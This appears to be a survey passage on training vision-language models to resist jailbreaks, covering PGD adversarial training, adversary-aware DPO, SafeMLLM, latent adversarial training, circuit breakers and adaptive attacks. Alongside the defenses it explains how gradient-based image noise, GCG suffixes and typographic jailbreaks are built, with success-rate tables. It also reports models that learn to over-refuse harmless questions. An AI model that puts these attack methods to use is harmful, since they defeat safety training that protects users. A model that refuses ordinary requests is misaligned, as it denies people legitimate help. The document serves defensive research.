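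Balanced pairs must also vary the image while keeping the question fixed, or the model could still decide from the text alone. MSSBench does this, but *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* cites work that found labeling artifacts even in that benchmark.

Developers could check for such cues before training by fitting two simple classifiers to predict which examples have refusals, one using only the first word of the question and the other using only the image. If either classifier did well, developers could reword questions or add pairs until it no longer did. In VLGuard, this would mean adding harmful questions that begin with "what", harmless ones that begin with "share", and harmless questions about the harmful images.

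## Adversarial training against perturbed pixels

The images in refusal datasets and ranked pairs are mostly ordinary photographs or generated pictures, but an attacker who can compute gradients isn't limited to those. Zong and colleagues, for instance, could still make LLaVA more toxic with optimized noise after VLGuard training. Adversarial training is the standard defense against such noise in image classification.

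### The min-max objective and its cost

For an image x, a question q and a desired answer y, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L_θ(x + δ, q, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

The inner maximization finds the noise δ that does the most damage within the perturbation budget ε. The outer minimization changes the weights to reduce that damage. Changing the weights also changes the model's weak points, so the developer has to compute new noise for every update.

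Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating

δ ← clip(δ + η · sign(∇L), −ε, +ε)

The gradient ∇L shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so each pixel moves by the same step size η. The clip is the projection, which returns any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one.

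Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) and a step of 2/255 (about 0.008). If the gradient is positive at each step, the pixel moves to 0.508, 0.516, 0.524 and then 0.531, which is the upper bound. The projection would undo a fifth step in the same direction. If the gradient turned negative, the pixel would move back down by 2/255. Each step updates all 338,688 color values in a LLaVA-1.5 input image at once.

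An ordinary update runs the model forward once and backward once. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, since the gradient depends on the noise found so far. An update with ten steps therefore takes about eleven pairs of passes, which have to run one after another. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, put the usual extra computation at five to ten times. Taking fewer steps reduces the computation, but the model then trains against a weaker attack.

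### Adversary-aware DPO

*Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used a two-stage adversarial training method to strengthen refusals. Each harmful request in the data has a safe answer y_w and a harmful one y_l, as in ordinary preference training.

The first stage produces the reference model that DPO needs. For each harmful request, PGD finds the noise δ* that makes the harmful answer y_l most likely. The team then trains the model to give the safe answer despite the noise, and to answer ordinary questions as before:

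L = −log p_θ(y_w | x + δ*, q) − λ · log p_θ(y_u | x_u, q_u)

The subscript u marks an ordinary example with a clean image, and λ sets how much those examples count.

In the second stage, the team runs DPO with this model, π_AT, as the reference, and computes new noise as the weights change:

L = −log σ(β · [log(π_θ(y_w | x + δ*, q) / π_AT(y_w | x, q)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x + δ*, q) / π_AT(y_l | x, q))])

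The model being trained gets the noisy image, and the reference model gets the clean one. Suppose training starts from the reference model, as is usual, and the noise raises the log-probability of the harmful answer by 20 and lowers that of the safe answer by 10. The bracket is then −30. With β at 0.01, the value used for LLaVA-1.5, the loss starts at 0.85 rather than DPO's usual 0.69, and the model has to cancel the effect of the noise to get back to 0.69.

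The training set has only 200 harmful examples: 80 image-text pairs from HarmBench, 40 HarmBench texts with blank images, and 80 more that the team made from HarmBench texts using typed images or an image generator. Another 500 examples from LLaVA's instruction data are meant to preserve ordinary ability.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first attack optimizes a separate image for each of 200 HarmBench requests, and the second optimizes one noise pattern for all of them. The third pairs text jailbreak prompts with related images.

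| Training | ASR, noise per request | ASR, one noise pattern | ASR, jailbreak text | MM-Vet | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 64.5% | 42.0% | 29.9 | 202 |
| Supervised | 76.0% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 28.6 | 201 |
| DPO | 33.0% | 12.0% | 9.6% | 28.9 | 198 |
| DPO with the robust reference | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 23.3 | 187 |
| DPO with the loss on noisy images | 8.5% | 7.5% | 9.1% | 28.9 | 193 |
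| Full method | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 24.2 | 184 |

Supervised training cut the attack success rate (ASR) on jailbreaks typed into images from 22.2% to 0.5%, but it barely helped against noise made for each request. DPO did much better against this noise, and the full method let through one request in 200. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, ASR on the same attack fell from 48.5% to zero.

The robust reference accounted for most of the safety gain on LLaVA-1.5 and most of the loss in general performance. With the noisy loss alone, ASR fell from 33.0% to 8.5% while MM-Vet stayed at DPO's level, which some developers might prefer. It's unclear how much the DPO stage contributes after the first stage, because the comparison doesn't include the robust reference model by itself.

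The full method lowered the MM-Vet score by 5.7 points, nearly a fifth of the original. Weng and colleagues suspect that the model became too cautious. The score on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, rose by a point, which fits that explanation. But the lower score on OCRBench could also mean that the model reads text less well. The team used false alarms on MM-Vet's harmless questions to choose λ, so MM-Vet isn't a fully independent measure of how much the method hurts performance.

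The near-zero ASRs on noise come from a favorable test, because the training and test attacks both use gradients to make harmful answers likely and both take their requests from HarmBench, though from different parts of it. The jailbreak texts come from a different source, so the fall from 42.0% to 0.2% is better evidence that the training generalizes. On LLaVA-1.6, ASR on those texts fell from 56.2% to 8.4%. Weng and colleagues don't report their perturbation budget or number of attack steps, so it is hard to judge how strong the training attack was.

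The model may also have learned a new shortcut from the training data. Noise appears only on images paired with harmful requests, so the model could have learned to refuse whenever an image looks noisy, much as VLGuard-trained LLaVA learned to refuse questions that begin with "share". MM-Vet can't reveal this because its images are clean. Researchers could check by adding the same kind of noise to images with harmless questions and counting the refusals.

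The team's plots of last-layer activations show that noise moved harmful requests toward the harmless ones in the original LLaVA-1.5. After adversary-aware training, harmful requests with noise stayed closer to the harmful group, but supervised training didn't have this effect. This may mean that the model recognized the harm despite the noise, but a model that treated noise itself as a sign of danger could produce the same plot.

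### Perturbing the image and the text together

In *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) attack both the image and text inputs during training. Their method, ProEAT (later renamed E²AT), trains the projector and the language backbone but leaves the vision encoder unchanged.

PGD perturbs the image with a budget of 8/255, apparently in ten steps. For the text, the team runs 20 rounds of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens that makes a harmful answer more likely when it follows the request. The model then learns to refuse the altered request and to answer ordinary ones:

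L = w_adv · L_refuse(x + δ, q + suffix) + w_clean · L_answer(x, q)

The two losses are weighted by their running averages, so the loss that has recently been larger counts for more. For example, averages of 1.4 and 0.6 would give weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The full loss also has a term that compares the model with a reference copy.

The harmful data consist of AdvBench's 520 requests paired with noisy ImageNet photographs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, average ASR on five kinds of attack from the JailBreakV-28K test set fell from 45.2% to 5.4%, compared with 11.2% for VLGuard. On MM-SafetyBench, ASR fell from 29% to 1%, while VLGuard reached zero. Accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a small test of conversation about images, rose from 54.5% to 57.7%.

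These test attacks are text jailbreaks, FigStep and related pictures, and none uses optimized pixel noise, so some of the improvement may come from training on refusals. A trial with Bunny-1.0-4B, a smaller VLM, gives some evidence that the noise matters. Average ASR was 27% after training with text suffixes alone, no better than before, and 7% after training with noise alone. It's odd, though, that training on 520 harmful requests with suffixes didn't help.

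The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Different tables give LLaVA's ASR as 18%, 7% or 4% on FigStep and 0%, 27% or 16% on related pictures, always with an accuracy of 57.7%. The last pair, 4% and 16%, matches a version in which the team trained only the projector, so one table may combine the results of two models. For Bunny, the main results list an average ASR of 0.2% and an accuracy of 54.7%. In a separate table, the model has that accuracy after one pass over the data, when 17% of FigStep attacks still succeeded. After the second pass, FigStep's ASR was zero, but accuracy had dropped to 52.7%. ProEAT probably does make these models much harder to jailbreak, but the claim that it lowers accuracy by only about one point is weakly supported.

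Replacing varied refusals written by GPT-4 with one stock apology lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 57.7% to 50.5%. This agrees with the VLGuard experiments, in which stock apologies caused much of the loss of ordinary ability.

### Hardening only the vision encoder

Developers can avoid running the language model during training by making only the encoder robust. FARE (2024) fine-tunes a copy of CLIP so that its vectors for a noisy image stay close to the original encoder's vectors for the clean image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add a second loss term that keeps the noisy image closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They train with ten PGD steps at 4/255 on captioned photographs, then put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining anything else.

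Under attacks that changed pixels by up to 4/255, LLaVA's average accuracy on four visual question answering tests rose from 0.4% with ordinary CLIP to 24.5%. FARE reached 23.6%. On clean images, accuracy fell from 55.3% to 47.5%, slightly below FARE's. The largest loss was on TextVQA, where accuracy dropped from 45.3% to 25.2%, so a hardened encoder can make a VLM much worse at reading text in images.

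### Adversarial pretraining and instruction tuning

*Double Visual Defense* starts much earlier. Instead of repairing a finished encoder, its team trained a new CLIP model on noisy images from the outset. During this training, the noise pushes each image toward the wrong captions. The training had three stages:

| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
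| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Most of the samples were small images attacked for only two steps each, which kept the amount of compute manageable. Even so, the run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

The team built two kinds of VLM on this encoder. ΔLLaVA uses ordinary visual instruction tuning, while Δ²LLaVA uses an adversarial version in which PGD perturbs the image to make the correct next token less likely and the model learns to predict that token anyway. The team trained one Δ²LLaVA model with three PGD steps at 4/255 and another with five steps at 8/255, using LoRA to save computation. The 8/255 model took about a day and a half to train on 32 GPUs. A LLaVA with ordinary CLIP collapsed under adversarial instruction tuning, so this stage seems to need an encoder that is already robust.

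Each cell below gives the score on clean images, then under attack at 4/255 and at 8/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions, and the other two columns give percent accuracy.

| Model | COCO captions | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 71.5 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| LLaVA, FARE encoder | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 66.4 / 30.5 / 20.7 | 26.2 / 10.2 / 4.2 |
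| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 74.8 / 59.6 / 41.1 | 42.7 / 29.8 / 17.7 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 8/255 | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 69.5 / 61.0 / 52.4 | 38.2 / 32.4 / 22.5 |

Pretraining accounts for most of the robustness. Adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy by 11.3 points under the stronger attack but only 1.4 under the weaker one, and lowered it by 5.3 points on clean images.

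The comparison with ordinary CLIP and FARE isn't quite fair, because the new encoder is larger, takes higher-resolution images and learned from a much bigger public dataset. A LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder that takes images of the same size as ΔLLaVA's scored 76.6% on clean VQAv2 images and 1,511 on MME. ΔLLaVA scored 75.9% and 1,442, while Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 8/255, scored 69.4% and 1,326. Robust pretraining therefore reduces clean performance slightly and robust instruction tuning reduces it moderately, but few developers could afford to repeat the pretraining.

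### Wrong descriptions and jailbreaks

The encoder studies and *Double Visual Defense* mostly measure whether noise makes a VLM misdescribe an image or answer a harmless question incorrectly. A jailbreak instead makes a harmful answer more likely.

A VLM can describe perturbed images correctly and still be unsafe. If it answers a harmful request when the image is clean, the attacker doesn't need to perturb it, and even an encoder that perfectly preserves the image's content won't prevent the harmful answer. Conversely, a model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken but is useless for describing images.

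Tests of hardened encoders on jailbreaks without optimized noise support this distinction. When Lu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a FARE-style encoder, the average ASR on JailBreakV-28K fell only from 45.2% to 43.8%, and FigStep's ASR fell from 36% to 34%. In mPLUG-Owl2, another VLM, robust training of the encoder cut FigStep's ASR from 32% to 4%, but text jailbreaks remained nearly as effective. Robust encoders can lose much of their ability to read text, so mPLUG-Owl2 may have failed to read the requests in FigStep's images.

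Wang and colleagues ran a test somewhat closer to a jailbreak, trying to force their VLMs to output one of six exact strings, such as a false claim about vaccines or advice to sell stocks. At 4/255, the attack succeeded every time on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and never on any of the robust models. This shows that robust training can stop an attacker from dictating the output. But an exact string unrelated to the image is a hard target, whereas a jailbreaker can accept any useful harmful answer, and the model may already be close to giving one.

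It would be informative to run the attack that Weng and colleagues used, with noise for each harmful request, on Δ²LLaVA, and to test whether their own model can still describe a noisy image. Training on both goals might work better than training on either alone. Harmless questions about noisy images would teach the model to keep answering, and harmful ones would teach it to refuse, so noise would no longer be a cue for refusal.

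### Larger perturbations than in training

A budget of 8/255 makes sense if the noise has to escape notice, for example when someone plants an altered image on a web page for another person's VLM to read. But a user trying to jailbreak a model can upload an image with as much visible noise as they like, so how the model handles noise above its training budget matters a great deal for jailbreaks.

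Robustness seems to decline gradually once perturbations exceed the limit used in training. The caption-trained encoder from 2026 was trained on perturbations of up to 4/255. With it, LLaVA's average question answering accuracy was 30.1% at 2/255, 24.5% at 4/255 and 16.6% at 8/255. With ordinary CLIP, accuracy at 8/255 was zero. The protection is still modest, because LLaVA got most answers wrong even within the training limit.

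*Double Visual Defense* also tested the forced strings at a budget of 16/255, twice the largest used in its training. The attack ran for 5,000 steps on ten images for each string. It succeeded in 65.0% of cases against LLaVA with the FARE encoder, 20.0% against Δ²LLaVA tuned at 4/255, and 3.3% (two of 60) against the version tuned at 8/255.

The attack made the model's descriptions much worse even where it failed. The 8/255 copy never wrote the attacker's target string, a command to send an email, but its caption score fell from 113.9 at a perturbation of 4/255 and 111.0 at 8/255 to 42.1 at 16/255. The ASR for that string is zero because it doesn't measure caption quality.

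In some of the images optimized against Δ²LLaVA at 16/255, Wang and colleagues could make out parts of the target string, although the attack had only adjusted pixels to make that output more likely. With enough room to change the image, the optimization had begun to produce a typographic attack. Noise training isn't designed to stop such attacks, because a model that reads images well should be able to read the words. The researchers suggest adding images of text to the training. To resist jailbreaks, the model would also have to learn which written requests to refuse.

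## Adversarial training on embeddings and hidden activations

Training a VLM against both altered images and altered text, as in *E²AT*, requires running PGD through the vision encoder and searching over combinations of words, both of which are slow. Developers can avoid both steps by using gradients to perturb activations inside the language backbone, where images and words are both represented as vectors. One perturbation can then simulate an attack on either kind of input.

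Adversarial training can alter the embeddings at the backbone's input or the hidden activations in later layers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) treats word embeddings as the network's first hidden state, so the main difference is depth. Both approaches rely on the assumption that a model that resists arbitrary changes to its internal vectors will also resist the changes that real images and text can cause.

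### How SafeMLLM works

*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeMLLM, which alternates between attacking the model and training it. Each round uses four harmful text requests. For each request x, GPT-4 Turbo writes a compliant opening c, such as "Sure, here are the steps", and a refusal r.

The team places eight learned vectors, P_h, before the request and another eight, P_t, after it. The front vectors take the place of an adversarial image, which comes before the text in these VLMs, and the back vectors take the place of an adversarial suffix. Both sets start out as word embeddings. The team then keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the vectors in 40 gradient steps to reduce

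L_attack = −log p(c | P_h, x, P_t) − λ · log σ(log p(c | P_h, x, P_t) − log p(r | P_h, x, P_t))

The first term makes the agreeable opening more likely. The second, the contrastive term, makes that opening more likely relative to the refusal and has a weight λ of 0.1.

Suppose log p(c) is −20 and log p(r) is −12. The difference is −8, so the contrastive term adds about 0.8 to the loss. If the attack raises log p(c) to −5 and lowers log p(r) to −15, the term adds almost nothing and has little further effect on the attack. Lowering the refusal's probability directly would have no natural stopping point, and the team argues that it could make the model write nonsense.

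Next, the team fixes the vectors and updates the model with the two answers swapped:

L_defense = −log p(r | P_h, x, P_t) − λ · log σ(log p(r | P_h, x, P_t) − log p(c | P_h, x, P_t))

At the same time, a utility loss trains the model to answer ordinary questions about real images:

L_utility = −log p(answer | image, question)

Training updates LoRA weights in the backbone and the projector, while the vision encoder stays frozen. It runs for 250 rounds with 100 harmful requests and 500 ordinary examples, and takes about four hours on one A100 GPU.

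The contrastive term resembles the DPO loss without a reference model. Like the DPO loss, it can fall while both answers become less likely. When the team used only the contrastive terms for attack and defense, the trained models often produced meaningless word fragments. The other term in the defense loss prevents this by making the refusal itself likely.

### SafeMLLM's results against six attacks

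Yin and colleagues tested two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. They compared SafeMLLM with VLGuard and with two methods that harden only the language backbone. R2D2 trains the backbone on adversarial text suffixes, while CAT trains it on perturbed embeddings. The team then reconnected each hardened backbone to the original encoder and projector.

ImgJP optimizes one image to make the model begin its replies to 25 harmful requests by agreeing, and the image is then tested on 100 other requests. VAA optimizes an image to make the model produce toxic text. Neither attack limits how much the pixels can change. GCG searches for a text suffix, and AutoDAN searches for more natural jailbreak wording.

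Each cell gives the ASR for LLaVA-1.5-7B, then LLaVA-1.5-13B, then the average across all six models. VLGuard has no six-model average because its developers had released only LLaVA versions.

| Attack | Original | VLGuard | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 75% / 59% / 64.0% | 88% / 36% / – | 61% / 27% / 32.0% | 9% / 4% / 19.8% | 6% / 0% / 1.5% |
| VAA | 42.5% / 55.0% / 35.8% | 10.0% / 7.5% / – | 12.5% / 22.5% / 12.0% | 2.5% / 2.5% / 4.6% | 0% / 0% / 0.4% |
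| GCG | 62% / 64% / 59.0% | 79% / 26% / – | 32% / 46% / 23.2% | 3% / 3% / 9.7% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| AutoDAN | 89% / 76% / 81.2% | 81% / 61% / – | 25% / 47% / 41.3% | 27% / 31% / 26.0% | 1% / 0% / 0.2% |
| FigStep | 40% / 46% / 35.0% | 2% / 0% / – | 40% / 42% / 26.0% | 12% / 22% / 18.7% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 21.6% / 29.0% / 16.5% | 0% / 0% / – | 19.1% / 23.5% / 11.4% | 8.0% / 8.6% / 7.9% | 0% / 0% / 0.1% |

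ImgJP, an attack that optimizes a single image for use with all requests, jailbroke the VLGuard-trained LLaVA-7B on 88% of requests, even though the same model answered only 2% of FigStep requests. The attack succeeded on 6% of requests with SafeMLLM and 75% with the untreated model. The higher rate with VLGuard than without it doesn't prove that VLGuard made the model more vulnerable, because the result depends on how well one optimization run went, and VLGuard lowered the attack's success rate on the larger model.

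The two backbone-only methods show why continuous perturbations might suit VLMs. CAT left the two LLaVA models far less vulnerable to optimized images than R2D2 did, although neither method trained on images. But after CAT training, ImgJP still succeeded on half the requests to MiniGPT-4-13B, and FigStep had an ASR of 22% on LLaVA-13B. SafeMLLM may have done better because it trained the backbone and projector together, but the methods also used different losses and data.

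The white-box attacks targeted the finished models, but ImgJP and GCG optimize for responses that open with agreement, as did the attack used in SafeMLLM's training. VAA has a different goal and FigStep uses no optimization, so the low success rates of those two attacks are better evidence that the defense generalizes. Those tests were small, with 40 requests for VAA and 50 for FigStep. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

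The front vectors seem to stand in for an image. Removing them from training raised ImgJP's attack success rate (ASR) on InstructBLIP-13B from zero to 23%, while removing the back vectors raised it only to 1%. Neither change had much effect on LLaVA-13B. Removing the contrastive terms raised ASR to 23% on MiniGPT-4-13B and 18% on InstructBLIP-13B, but left it at zero on LLaVA-13B.

### What SafeMLLM costs in ordinary ability

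The team removed the utility loss and had GPT-4 Turbo rate, on a scale of 1 to 10, the 13B models' answers to 100 ordinary questions. MiniGPT-4's average fell from 6.81 with the utility loss to 2.10 without it, and InstructBLIP's fell from 7.34 to 1.97. The models had started refusing harmless questions, including one about the number of sinks in a bathroom. LLaVA's average fell only from 7.45 to 7.29, so the utility loss matters more for some models than for others.

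When training includes the utility loss, performance appears to drop only slightly, but the test is small and narrow. Its 100 questions come from the same dataset as the training examples, LLaVA-Instruct-80K, though the two sets don't overlap. A model could keep doing well on questions in that style while losing other abilities.

MM-Vet, which has 217 questions, is a useful second check. After SafeMLLM training, total scores rose slightly for LLaVA-7B, from 32.2 to 32.5, and for four of the other five models. But scores for reading text fell from 22.6 to 13.5 for InstructBLIP-7B and from 14.2 to 9.3 for MiniGPT-4-13B. Poorer reading could explain part of these two models' improvement on FigStep, but it can't explain the LLaVA models' improvement, because their reading scores didn't fall.

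Neither test contains harmless requests that sound alarming, which a cautious model might wrongly refuse. The near-zero ASRs could therefore come with more over-refusal than these scores reflect.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs hidden activations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), a study of text models, uses it as a comparison method with the objective

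min over θ, max over δ, of L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), y) − L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖₂ < 6.0

Here f_θ computes the activations at a chosen layer, and g_θ is the rest of the network. The safe answer is y, the harmful answer is ỹ, and L is high when an answer is unlikely. The perturbation δ therefore makes the harmful answer more likely relative to the safe one, and training changes the weights to reverse this. The researchers used 16 steps of PGD to search for δ at the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24.

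*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) uses a more targeted perturbation, also on text models. It simulates a jailbreak that removes the features associated with refusal, then trains the model to refuse without them. The method masks only part of the activations, which is meant to leave unrelated behavior unchanged. A VLM version would be interesting if images weaken the same refusal signal, but D'Incà and colleagues found that images moved Gemma3-4B's activations toward refusal.

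Yin and colleagues tried ordinary LAT on LLaVA-1.5, perturbing the activations for both image and text tokens at the embedding layer and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They also tried a version of SafeMLLM that perturbs a real image instead of the eight front vectors.

| Model | What training perturbed | Time per round | ImgJP ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pixels and back vectors | 84.4 seconds | 5% |
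| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Hidden activations (LAT) | 55.7 seconds | 10% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Front and back vectors (SafeMLLM) | 20.7 seconds | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Pixels and back vectors | 263.6 seconds | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Hidden activations (LAT) | 192.4 seconds | 3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Front and back vectors (SafeMLLM) | 38.7 seconds | 0% |

LAT greatly reduced ASR from the original 75% and 59%, though SafeMLLM did slightly better. SafeMLLM came within one answer in 100 of the pixel version. It ran about four times as fast as that version on the smaller model and seven times as fast on the larger one. Most of the speedup comes from using eight vectors in place of LLaVA's 576 image tokens. LAT avoids gradients through the encoder, but the backbone still processes all 576 tokens at every attack step. GPU memory differed much less. SafeMLLM used about 8% less than the pixel version on the 7B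 model.

### Adversary-aware DPO with hidden perturbations

Weng and colleagues also made a version of adversary-aware DPO that perturbs activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Instead of changing the image to make the harmful answer y_l more likely, they look for

δ* = the δ that maximizes log g_θ(y_l | h_θ(x, q) + δ)

where h_θ gives the activations for the image and text together. They can use this perturbation to train the robust reference model, in the DPO loss, or in both.

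Each cell in the next table gives the result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, then LLaVA-1.6-7B. The noise and jailbreak-text attacks are the same as in the pixel experiments, and the mixed image attacks are samples from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench.

| Training | ASR, noise per request | ASR, mixed image attacks | ASR, jailbreak text | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 33.0% / 7.0% | 8.8% / 7.1% | 9.6% / 27.1% | 28.9 / 38.3 |
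| Adversarial loss only, pixels | 8.5% / 3.5% | 3.4% / 4.9% | 9.1% / 21.3% | 28.9 / 38.9 |
| Adversarial loss only, activations | 31.5% / 12.0% | 23.1% / 8.5% | 14.9% / 29.1% | 28.9 / 39.6 |
| Full method, pixels | 0.5% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.2% / 8.4% | 24.2 / 37.6 |
| Full method, activations | 2.0% / 10.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.2% / 24.9% | 25.1 / 42.6 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the full method works about as well when it perturbs activations as when it perturbs pixels. When only the DPO loss is adversarial, the activation version is far worse, with an attack success rate of 31.5% compared with 8.5% for the pixel version. The activation version barely improves on ordinary DPO against optimized noise and is clearly worse against the mixed image attacks. The hidden perturbations seem to have interfered here with what the model would otherwise have learned.

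Weng and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to patterns in its hidden space and failed to generalize to natural harmful requests. That is plausible, but the size of the perturbation could also be the problem. They don't report the size, so it is hard to tell whether the training attack was too weak, too strong or of the wrong kind.

The safety results on LLaVA-1.6 are less encouraging. Even the full method on activations left an ASR of 10.5% against optimized noise, higher than ordinary DPO's 7.0%. But it kept nearly all of the original MM-Vet score of 43.1, while the pixel version lost more than five points. Perturbing activations may therefore have been a milder form of training for this model, protecting it less but preserving more of its general ability.

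### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) also change hidden activations, but without searching for attacks during training. Their method, called circuit breakers, trains the model so that its internal state while producing harmful text no longer resembles the original model's. The idea is that many different jailbreaks have to produce similar internal states to get a harmful answer, so disrupting those states should work against attacks not included in training.

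Let h₀ be an activation in the original model and h_θ the activation in the model under training. The loss has two parts:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_θ(harmful), h₀(harmful)))

L_retain = ‖h_θ(ordinary) − h₀(ordinary)‖₂

The two models start with the same activations, so the cosine similarity is 1. Training lowers the similarity for harmful text until it reaches zero, where the two activations are at right angles, and does not push it any lower. Representation misdirection, the unlearning method, instead moves harmful activations toward a fixed random direction. A loss of that kind failed to converge in the team's tests.

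The full loss changes over T training steps:

L = α · (1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α · (t/2T) · L_retain

At first all the weight is on rerouting. By the end, both parts have equal weight.

The team used LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B as the VLM and froze its encoder and projector. They trained LoRA weights in layers 14 to 16 and applied the rerouting loss at layer 16, to all tokens after the image. Some harmful examples were text only. Others paired ordinary photographs with harmful questions and answers, which an uncensored language model wrote from descriptions of the photographs.

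They then used PGD against the finished model on 133 harmful image-text pairs, with 1,000 steps and a budget of 32/255, and checked the answers by hand. Compliance under attack fell from 91.0% for the original model to 14.3%. Without optimized noise, it fell from 77.4% to 2.3%. A safety prompt also reduced compliance to 12.0% without the noise, but it did not help under attack, when compliance was 96.2%. Scores on MMMU and a conversation test stayed within half a point of the original model's.

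This is a strong result for a method that does not train on adversarial images. The 14.3% still means that 19 attacks succeeded. PGD also optimized only for an agreeable opening, which a model can give before a circuit breaker interrupts the harmful content. Researchers later broke circuit breakers with attacks designed to defeat them. The team measured refusals of ordinary requests only on text models, where they rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3.

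*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether circuit breakers trained on text alone protect Chameleon-7B, an early-fusion model, against jailbreak images. The defense reduced the attack success rate of one kind of optimized image from 71.3% to zero, and of another from 70.0% to 3.8%. GCG text suffixes still worked 10.0% of the time.

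The protection transferred from text to images, but circuit breakers often made Chameleon produce gibberish. The researchers did not count answers with more than 15 unusual characters as successful attacks. With the images whose attack success rate was zero, the model refused only 66.2% of requests. Its responses to the remaining third were neither refusals nor counted as harmful, and some were probably unusable text.

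### Can a real image cause the same perturbations?

An attacker can't use an image to set a backbone's inputs to arbitrary values. LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens contain about 2.4 million numbers, roughly seven times as many as the image has color values, so images can produce only a small part of the possible inputs. Most arbitrary perturbations of the image tokens therefore don't correspond to any image, and training against them could make the model less capable for no benefit.

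Perturbing vectors may not cover everything an image can do. SafeMLLM's eight front vectors contain only 32,768 numbers. Although each vector can take values that no image token can, 576 image tokens together might have effects that eight vectors can't reproduce. A limit on hidden perturbations, such as LAT's 6.0, may also be smaller than the change that an optimized image causes at the same layer.

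Experiments on Chameleon offer some evidence that unconstrained embeddings can have effects that images cannot. Chameleon converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, a step that blocks gradients. Rando and colleagues got around this by temporarily replacing the step with a small network. When the network could output any embedding, the resulting images jailbroke the model on 70.0% of requests, but none worked once the real tokenizer was restored. When the network had to output probabilities over the real vocabulary, restoring the tokenizer reduced ASR from 71.3% to 47.5%.

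The first set of images must have depended on embeddings that the real tokenizer couldn't produce. The second set shows that real images could still jailbreak the model, so a defense against them is useful. LLaVA has no such tokenizer and passes small changes in an image on to the backbone, so the gap between free embeddings and real images may be narrower in LLaVA. SafeMLLM closely matches pixel training against ImgJP, which is consistent with this, but the result comes from one attack on one family of models.

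Researchers could measure the overlap more directly by optimizing images against a VLM, recording how much each image moves the activations at every layer, and checking whether the training perturbations are as large in the same directions. They could also search for images that reproduce a given training perturbation. If the search usually failed, limiting training to perturbations that images can produce might preserve more of the model's ability without making it easier to jailbreak with an image.

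## Attacks designed against the trained defense

The developers of most trained VLM defenses, including SafeMLLM, chose and ran the attacks that their models resisted. A determined attacker can study the finished defense and then design an attack against it.

### What a fair test needs

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a defense should be tested against attackers who know how it works and have ample computing power. By their standard, a defense that a GPU cluster can defeat in a day isn't secure, even if few users would go to that trouble.

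An attacker who knows how a VLM was defended uses that knowledge mostly to choose the right objective. Many white-box attacks optimize only for an agreeable opening, but a model with circuit breakers can begin this way and then lapse into gibberish, and an unlearned model may write irrelevant text without ever refusing. To test either defense fairly, the attack has to optimize for harmful content in the rest of the answer and compute gradients through the defended weights.

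The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each run of an attack has a 20% chance of success on a request, ten independent runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With only one attempt per request, the reported rate would be 20%.

Papers also tend to report a separate ASR for each attack, although the attacker needs only one that works. For N requests, the more useful figure is

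worst-case ASR = (1/N) · Σ over requests i of [ max over attacks a of s(a, i) ]

where s(a, i) is 1 if attack a gets a harmful answer to request i, and 0 otherwise. If three attacks each succeed on 10% of requests, the worst-case rate can be anywhere from 10% to 30%, depending on how much those requests overlap.

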